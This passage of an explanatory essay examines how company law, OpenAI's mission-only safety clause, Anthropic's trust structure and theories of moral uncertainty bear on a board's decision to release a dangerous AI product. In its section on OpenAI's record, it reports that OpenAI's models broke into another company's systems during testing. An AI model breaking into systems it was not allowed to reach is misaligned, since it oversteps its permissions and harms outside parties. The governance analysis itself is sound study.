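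However, a duty to put legality first does not require directors to put safety first. They may choose the early release in the release example if no law forbids it. The protection the *Massey* rule gives the public therefore depends on what legislators and regulators have already prohibited, which is often very little when a technology is new.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) added that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the risks most critical to the business. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and that reports of contamination had reached managers but not the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that food safety is plainly a critical risk for a company that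 makes only ice cream, and it let the lawsuit go ahead. In 2021, the Court of Chancery relied on *Marchand* when it let stockholders sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX.

In the release example, the *Marchand* duty would require a system for telling the board about a danger like the 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. An informed board with no conflict of interest could then release the product or wait, and the business judgment rule would protect either decision. Directors owe this duty to the company, so any damages they pay go to the company. People harmed by its product have to bring their own claims.

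### Balancing without weights

The law for public benefit corporations goes further by making outsiders' interests count for their own sake. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that directors of ordinary companies can usually get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. Directors of a public benefit corporation can make large sacrifices openly and for years.

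The statute does not specify how directors should balance the interests of stockholders, the people affected and the public benefit, and Delaware's courts have not settled the question. Fried and Reiter read the law as letting directors weight the three equally, or give stockholders' profit 20% of the weight and the other two 40% each.

Nearly all the disagreements about balancing therefore remain unresolved. In the release example, a board that used Hand's formula would release the product, and a board that used a disproportion factor of 4 would wait. Both would comply with the statute, which allows any informed and disinterested decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

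Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. People whom the company endangers have no right to sue under this provision. Even if stockholders win, they might collect nothing from the directors. OpenAI's charter, for example, protects directors from paying damages for bad balancing unless they had a conflict of interest.

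### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it restructured in October 2025. It had first proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control and required a special rule for safety decisions.

On safety and security issues, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors of the for-profit company to consider only its mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The company's charter adds that directors who follow this rule do not breach their duties to stockholders. On all other matters, the ordinary duty to balance applies.

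The clause in the OpenAI agreement excludes investors' returns from the decision, but it does not rank safety above the other aims of the company's mission. This is weaker than the description given by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who said that the agreement "requires primacy for safety and security", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, "benefits all of humanity", which could include curing diseases as well as avoiding a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter give the 2019 mission as ensuring that *safe* AGI is developed and benefits everyone, but the word "safe" does not appear in their summary of the 2025 version. The new charter mentions safe development separately, as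 something the company may support.

In the ordinary release example, the clause favours waiting, because with the $4 billion excluded, the only argument left for an early release is any good the product would do for humanity during the year. In the mission version, directors could weigh the 2,000 patients against the 90 expected deaths from an accident, but the clause does not specify whether a death the company causes should count for more than one it fails to prevent.

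A director might also consider money as a means to the mission, arguing that revenue pays for safety research and that a $4 billion loss would leave the company less able to protect people. The nonprofit also owned 26% of the company after the restructuring. If it bore that share of the loss, it would have $1.04 billion less to spend on its charitable work, which includes curing diseases. The clause forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests, but this stockholder is a charity with the same mission as the company. A strict reading would exclude the nonprofit's losses too, while a looser one would let directors consider about a quarter of the loss that the clause was supposed to exclude.

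OpenAI's nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, fears that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would better serve the public.

Besides the clause, the attorneys general relied on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which must approve the company's actions on safety and security and can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, although the other stockholders can remove up to a third of them in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the nonprofit neglects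 its mission, the attorneys general can take it to court. A public official can therefore act for the people OpenAI endangers, a protection the public benefit corporation statute does not provide.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's arrangements mainly concern who does the balancing. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes the ordinary duty to balance and gives no separate rule for safety decisions. It says it created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to help ensure that the company balances these goals responsibly. The trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested experts in subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

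The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that there are five classes of stock and only one was for sale to the public. Each of those shares carries one vote, but the public stockholders could not outvote the founders on a single seat even if they all voted the same way.

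This gives directors considerable freedom to put safety ahead of returns, since disappointed stockholders cannot vote them out. It also leaves them just as free to put returns first. The people Anthropic might endanger have no vote either and must rely on the trustees' judgment. Trustees who own no shares may still have other loyalties. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) questions whether the trust can represent humanity when it has only four trustees and one of them runs a leading national security think tank.

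Investors have also had a way to overrule the trust. In May 2026, before the share sale, Fried and Reiter reported that a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees, though Anthropic had not published the full details. Anthropic calls this power a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The power protects investors from reckless trustees but makes the trustees less able to protect the public when doing so is expensive.

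The table shows what each text would allow in the release example, assuming that both releasing and waiting are legal.

| Legal text | Rule | Ordinary version | Mission version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massey* | Legality before profit, always | Either | Either |
| *Marchand* | No ranking, but the board must monitor critical risks | Either, once the board is informed | Either, once the board is informed |
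| Public benefit corporation statute (the duty Anthropic describes) | Balancing, with no set weights | Either | Either |
| OpenAI's clause | No weight for investors' returns in safety decisions, then balancing within the mission | Wait, unless an early release serves the mission | Either |

None of these texts adopts threshold deontology, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, has something closer to a cut-off. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes it as committing the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of certain dangerous capabilities. The safety committee can also halt models below that level, so the combination resembles the British system of a ceiling on risk with judgment beneath it. But the framework did not specify the safeguards a model at the critical level would need. When a model called Astra reached that level for hacking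 in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing and had to work out the safeguards at the time.

### How OpenAI's rule has fared

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. The company had not pushed back, according to testimony reported by Not For Private Gain.

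That is sworn evidence that the committee uses its powers. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or how much the delays cost. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI accepts the committee's authority, or only that the delays cost OpenAI little. Some of the requests may have come before the clause, since the committee already had its powers in September 2024.

In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a flagship model in a competitive market probably costs money, so this counts in the company's favour. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman went further that month, telling the Council that no level of catastrophic AI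 risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that is the zero-risk rule, which is stricter than anything OpenAI's charter requires of its directors.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the break-in, and rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause.

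The incident is weak evidence of a breach, because the clause governs the reasons directors may consider, and people can cause an accident through carelessness without thinking about investors. To show a breach, critics would need evidence that directors accepted a danger to save time or money. OpenAI had resumed its tests three days after fixing an earlier problem, which could be explained by commercial haste or by a mistaken belief that the fix had worked. The California attorney general's office is investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

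The incident does reveal a gap in the rule. The clause binds directors, but employees decided how to run and supervise the tests. Not For Private Gain says that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about earlier warning signs. A rule about what directors may consider does little good if the facts never reach them, the problem *Marchand* addressed at Blue Bell.

The committee may also lack the means to investigate for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that, about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman,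 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. Owning such shares does not prove that anyone's judgment was affected, but it makes it harder for outsiders to trust that directors have disregarded financial interests.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards, saying it avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. After the Hugging Face incident, it announced new safeguards, temporarily slowed model training, and said that the committee would oversee the investigation. In November 2026, it let four outside organisations begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside assessors could give the committee some of the information it needs if they are free to report bad news.

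### What counts as a safety decision

The clause applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The agreement includes all decisions of the safety committee, but the documents defining the committee's authority are not public either. Fried and Reiter expect the clause to apply widely, because many AI projects raise some safety question. If they are right, directors will often have to ignore profit. If OpenAI interprets the phrase narrowly, the clause might cover little more than the final decision to release a model.

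Many earlier decisions affect safety without looking like safety decisions. The Not For Private Gain coalition regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying. A company could endanger more people by weakening a safety law than by releasing any one model. The coalition also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

Long-term financial commitments are particularly important because they can make a later pause unaffordable. Suppose the directors treat a contract for computing power as an ordinary business matter. They may then consider investors' returns and agree to huge fixed payments. Two years later, a model turns out to be dangerous, and the clause forbids them to consider investors. But a pause would now bankrupt the company, and they can argue that a bankrupt company cannot pursue its mission. They would then avoid a pause for financial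 reasons while still obeying the clause. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover any contract that makes a later pause much more expensive.

### Whether finance wins anyway

Some scholars think these structures make little difference to what companies do. Lévesque (2026) compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She concludes that all three, despite their different structures, end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She argues that this happens because advanced AI requires so much capital that companies must keep investors happy. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

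Others have reached similar conclusions by looking at who holds power inside AI companies. Weiss (2026) argues that outsiders appointed to protect a mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, cited by Fried and Reiter, suggests that employees paid in shares may come to care more about profit than about the mission, and that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

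Lévesque's "any" is too strong, because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic says it held back its Mythos model for four months. A defender of her view can reply that companies often postpone a product because a disaster would hurt their investors too. These delays are therefore consistent with a weaker version of her claim, that safety prevails when it costs fairly little. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally supports that version. Neither company has yet given up a large and lasting profit for the public's sake, which would be a clear counterexample.

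### When guardians backfire

Fried and Reiter worry, by contrast, that people appointed to protect a mission may do too much. They use the term "guardians" for those who can override investors and whom investors cannot replace. Guardians therefore answer to nobody, and because a mission is hard to measure, companies cannot reward them for achieving it. Fried and Reiter argue that without accountability or rewards, guardians can harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time.

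The first example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors and looked after the company's social mission. In 2021, the board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor because it objected to sales in the West Bank. US states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, partly because of the board's decision, Unilever gave the distributor everything it needed to sell the ice cream in the West Bank permanently.

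The second example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, which Fried and Reiter think was at least partly about safety. When an executive protested that the board could not have a duty to let the company fail, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him. Within days, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors had agreed to leave. Several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left, some to start competing companies.

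Two cases cannot show how often guardians fail. The paper also discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's board was not trying to prevent a danger to life, and Fried and Reiter concede that OpenAI's directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman. OpenAI's directors could also have acted less abruptly. Microsoft, the company's largest outside investor, had only a few minutes' notice, and the directors might have kept more employees on their side by explaining their reasons to them.

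The OpenAI episode supports Lévesque as much as it supports Fried and Reiter. The directors had full legal authority to put the mission first, and they used it. They lost because employees, many of whom owned a stake in the company, could leave and a rich partner was ready to hire them. Even a charter that requires directors to ignore investors cannot make investors provide more money or employees stay.

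Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help the public much, because companies without guardians would quickly take up any profitable projects the others abandoned. They advise regulators not to expect most companies to install guardians voluntarily, except perhaps with a kill switch that would make the guardians much weaker.

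## Choosing a rule when unsure which moral theory is right

Company law leaves most boards free to put safety first, adopt a threshold or weigh safety against returns. A board may study the arguments for each rule and still be unsure which is right. It cannot put off the decision by debating further, because if the promised release date passes first, the company has in effect chosen to wait.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses moral doubts that remain even when all the relevant facts are clear. In one example, Alice has £20 and knows how many children it would protect against malaria, but she doesn't know whether she must donate it or may spend it on a restaurant meal. The board in the release example is in a similar position, because its estimates are sound and only the moral question is open.

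Suppose the directors have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in plain weighing by Hand's formula, which favours releasing now. The remaining 0.4 is split between two stricter rules, lexical priority and threshold deontology, which both favour waiting.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that such doubts affect what people should do. On their view, if waiting is right, the company ought to wait, however confident its directors are in weighing. MacAskill and colleagues reply that something is wrong with choosing an act forbidden by every theory one takes seriously when another act is certainly permissible, even if the chosen act happens to be right.

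### Following the most likely theory

The simplest method, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory one finds most likely. Under this method, the board would release now. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) argues that the method gives consistent choices over time and avoids comparing how much is at stake on different theories.

However, the result depends on how the directors count theories. Suppose they divide their 0.6 credence in weighing equally between three versions, which value a death at $7 million, $10 million and $14.2 million. All three favour releasing now. If their credence is 0.25 in lexical priority and 0.15 in threshold deontology, lexical priority becomes the most likely single theory, and the company must wait even though the directors are still 60% confident that it should release.

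Gustafsson and Torpman would treat two theories as one only if the person deciding is certain never to face a case where they differ. That keeps the three versions separate, since they would differ about a delay costing $1 billion. MacAskill and colleagues object that real people would then have only a tiny credence in each theory. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of a view that gives priority to the worse off. Under the method, she would have to follow utilitarianism even when she was 98% sure it was wrong about the case at hand. Gustafsson himself later argued, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), that the method sometimes leads to a series of choices with less expected moral value than the opposite choices would have had.

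The board could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. Under that rule it would release now, however it divided up the theories. But the rule ignores how serious each mistake would be. If releasing is a grave wrong on the stricter rules, while waiting is only a minor waste on the weighing view, a 60% chance of being right is a poor reason to release.

Neither method can select a compromise that no theory ranks first. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan doesn't know whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both and seems the sensible choice, but both methods rule it out.

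### Counting what is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. For an option A and theories 1 to n,

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A),

where p is the credence in each theory and CW(A) is A's choiceworthiness on that theory.

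On the weighing view, releasing now is better by $2.72 billion, because waiting costs $4 billion and avoids deaths valued at only $1.28 billion. Leaving lexical priority aside for now, suppose the board's whole 0.4 credence is in a threshold rule that counts each death the company causes ten times. On that rule, waiting avoids deaths valued at $12.78 billion and is better by $8.78 billion. The board should then wait, even though it thinks releasing is probably right, because 0.4 × $8.78 billion is more than 0.6 × $2.72 billion.

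But the directors could also describe the same threshold rule as counting investors' money a tenth as much as the weighing view does, instead of counting deaths ten times as much. The rule would give the same instructions in every case, but waiting would then be better by only $0.88 billion, so the board should release.

| How the threshold rule differs from weighing | Credence × advantage of releasing | Credence × advantage of waiting | Decision |
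|---|---|---|---|
| Each death counts ten times as much | $1.63 billion | $3.51 billion | Wait |
| Each dollar counts a tenth as much | $1.63 billion | $0.35 billion | Release now |

Critics of the method doubt that anyone can compare stakes across moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the two descriptions are different theories, even though they always recommend the same acts. They argue by analogy that a world in which every object had twice its actual mass would differ from ours, even though all the ratios would be the same. To decide between the two descriptions, the directors should consider why they find the stricter rule plausible. The first description fits better if they believe that causing a death is worse than the weighing view allows, and the second fits better if they believe that money matters less.

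*Intertheoretic value comparison* (Tarsney 2018) suggests looking for theories that share enough principles to provide a common measure. Supporters of weighing and of the threshold rule might agree about everything except deaths that the company causes, including how much a charity should spend to save a life. The value they both put on money and on saving lives would then fix the scale, and on that scale the board should wait. This won't work for lexical priority, which has no exchange rate between money and lives.

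### When one theory drowns out the rest

One way to include lexical priority in the formula is to assign a value of minus infinity to releasing now. Any fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so a board that was 99.999% confident in weighing the duties against each other would still have to wait. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a theory the directors think is almost certainly false would determine their decision.

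Fanaticism does not reliably favour safety. If the directors give any credence to an absolute duty to keep promises, waiting also has a value of minus infinity, and the formula cannot rank the two options. MacAskill and colleagues note that almost any act has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some of being infinitely right, which leaves its expected choiceworthiness undefined.

The board could avoid this by giving absolute theories no credence. MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, because on some readings Kant and Anscombe held such theories. Their main reply is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. For example, someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter seems to have an overwhelming reason to go to church. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for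 moral uncertainty too, but they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

A theory with finite stakes could also dominate someone's moral decisions, even if they had very little credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine one on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney compares options by stochastic dominance rather than by averages. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

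Tarsney applies this to a man who has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to spend the day helping a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise outranks any amount of fun. Then helping the friend dominates going to the game only if the chance that he made a binding promise is at least 50%. By the same reasoning, the directors may release the product if their credence that releasing it is absolutely wrong is 0.4, but not if it is 0.5.

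The threshold falls if the other reasons are uncertain. If there is a 1 in 3 chance that the man's team will lose and he will have a miserable time, he must help his friend once the chance of a binding promise reaches 40%. Similarly, if there were a 1 in 3 chance that an early release would leave even the investors worse off than waiting would, the directors' credence of 40% would be just enough to require them to wait.

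Tarsney concedes that a 50% threshold is too lenient for the most serious wrongs, since a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents the threshold as a minimum, to which deontologists may add stricter demands. They could also give duties finite weights and average them, but he thinks this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. *Duty And Doubt* argues more optimistically that the central principles of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off.

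### Scoring each theory from 0 to 1

Another way to limit fanaticism is to score each theory's best option 1 and its worst option 0, so that a theory on which the stakes are enormous gets no extra influence. In the release example, this gives releasing now a score of 0.6 and waiting a score of 0.4.

Now suppose the managers find a third option, a limited release to closely supervised customers. It adds 18 expected deaths instead of 90 and costs investors $1.3 billion. Under weighing, this option scores 0.9. Under the stricter rules, it scores 0.8 if only expected deaths count. Its overall score is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.86, well above either of the others.

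Supporters of lexical priority could object to the score of 0.8, because their rule ranks options without measuring the distance between them. If both stricter rules scored the limited release 0 for causing avoidable deaths, it would get only 0.54 and the board should release fully.

The scores also depend on which options the board lists. Suppose someone proposes a ten-year delay that would cost investors $40 billion and be no safer than a one-year delay. Nobody would choose it, but it becomes the worst option on the weighing view. The one-year delay, which costs $4 billion, then looks almost harmless by comparison and gets the highest score.

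| Options on the list | Release now | Limited release | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now or wait a year | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| These and a limited release | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| These three and a ten-year delay | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| These three and shelving the product for good | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest a remedy. When setting the scale, the board should ignore any option that is worse than another on at least one theory and no better on the rest. That excludes the ten-year delay but not shelving the product, which is the safest option. If shelving also costs investors $40 billion, waiting a year still gets the highest score. Managers could therefore influence the result by choosing whether to mention shelving as an option.

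### Bargaining and moral parliaments

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also explore a method based on bargaining. They treat moral theories like people negotiating an agreement, with more bargaining power for the more likely theories. The board chooses the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is the option's score on each theory, d is the score of the fallback if there is no agreement, and p is the credence. Doubling all of one theory's scores multiplies every option's result by the same amount, so the board does not need to compare stakes across theories.

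If the fallback scores 0 on both sides, the limited release gets 0.9^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or about 0.86, while releasing now and waiting each get 0. Without the limited release, the method gives a lottery with a 60% chance of releasing now. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are uneasy about such lotteries because donors who want to split their money between two causes would not generally be as happy to let a coin toss decide which cause gets it all. A company would also struggle to explain to 300 million people why it had used a lottery to decide whether to endanger them.

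The choice of fallback can decide the outcome by itself. If the fallback is to wait, the stricter side already has its best outcome and would reject any release. If it is to keep the promised date, the weighing side would reject any delay. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible fallbacks and find none uniquely compelling.

Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's proposal of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Here weighing would have 60 delegates and the stricter rules 40. The delegates negotiate believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. Without a deal, the weighing delegates can expect a score of 0.6 and the others 0.4. Both groups do better than that by voting for the limited release. The option with the most votes then wins, so no lottery is actually held.

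This parliament resists fanaticism because a theory does not get more delegates when it implies higher stakes. But its decisions can be inconsistent. With three equally likely theories, a majority might prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any way of handling uncertainty will be too reckless, too timid or inconsistent in this way.

The outcome also depends on whether the delegates consider one decision or several. If the board also had to set the release date of a much safer product, the weighing delegates could accept a delay for the dangerous product in return for an early release of the safer one. They cannot make this trade if the board takes each decision separately. But a board that tried to settle all its future decisions at once would never finish.

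In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured a version of expected choiceworthiness over bargaining, but in the published version (2024) they call it an open question which is better. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, have since proposed a bargaining method that divides resources in proportion to credence in each moral theory, as many philanthropists already do. A company could divide its research budget this way, but it could not divide the decision to release a product that endangers everyone as soon as it is on sale.

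### Who pays for the directors' moral mistakes

All these methods start from the directors' own confidence in each moral theory. They may show that the directors acted reasonably given their beliefs, but that gives outsiders little reason to accept the danger. Suppose a factory owner is 60% sure that people living downstream have no claim to clean water. Polluting the river may be reasonable given his beliefs, but the people downstream can still complain that he risked their health based on a moral opinion they do not share.

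The two possible mistakes also affect different people. If the company waits and weighing was right, people who chose to invest lose money. If it releases and a stricter rule was right, it has wronged 300 million people who never agreed to rely on its directors' moral judgment. This difference between investors and outsiders is a reason for caution in the ordinary version of the example, but the stricter rules may already reflect it, so the board should avoid counting it twice. In the mission version, the patients who die if the board wrongly waits are outsiders too.

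*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) connects research on moral uncertainty with an old question in political philosophy, how a state can justify its laws to citizens who disagree about morality. A company could apply this idea by using the credences of a panel drawn from the people it would endanger. If there were only two options, each scored from 0 to 1, the company would have to wait whenever the panel's credence in the stricter rules was above 0.5. The panel could also be mistaken, but its members would not profit from the moral theory they chose.

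### Whether irreversible harm favours caution

When directors are in doubt, the irreversibility of a fatal accident gives them a further reason to wait only if they might learn something useful in the meantime. They have already counted the permanence of death by counting the 90 expected deaths. Waiting also causes permanent losses, even if the company can still release its product next year. The investors never recover their $4 billion, and in the mission version 2,000 patients die.

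Suppose the board can pause for a month to study the moral question. The pause costs investors $333 million and does not make the product safer. On the weighing view, it lowers the score of a release from 1 to about 0.88. Since the directors' credence in weighing is 0.6, the expected loss is about 0.07. If the study settled the question, the board would have a 0.4 chance of avoiding a release that scores 0 on the correct theory. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of settling the question is above about 18%.

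A month of study is unlikely to settle a dispute that philosophers have argued over for so long. The directors could use the time better by finding out whether a limited release is possible, or whether the people at risk would accept it in return for a share of the profits.

The case for caution is stronger if the harm would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The survivors of an accident that killed 100,000 people could compensate families, ban the product and make companies follow a stricter rule, but human extinction would leave nobody to discover that the directors had relied on the wrong moral theory. If waiting would let a reckless rival cause the same disaster, however, both options risk extinction, and the board has to compare how likely each is to lead to it.
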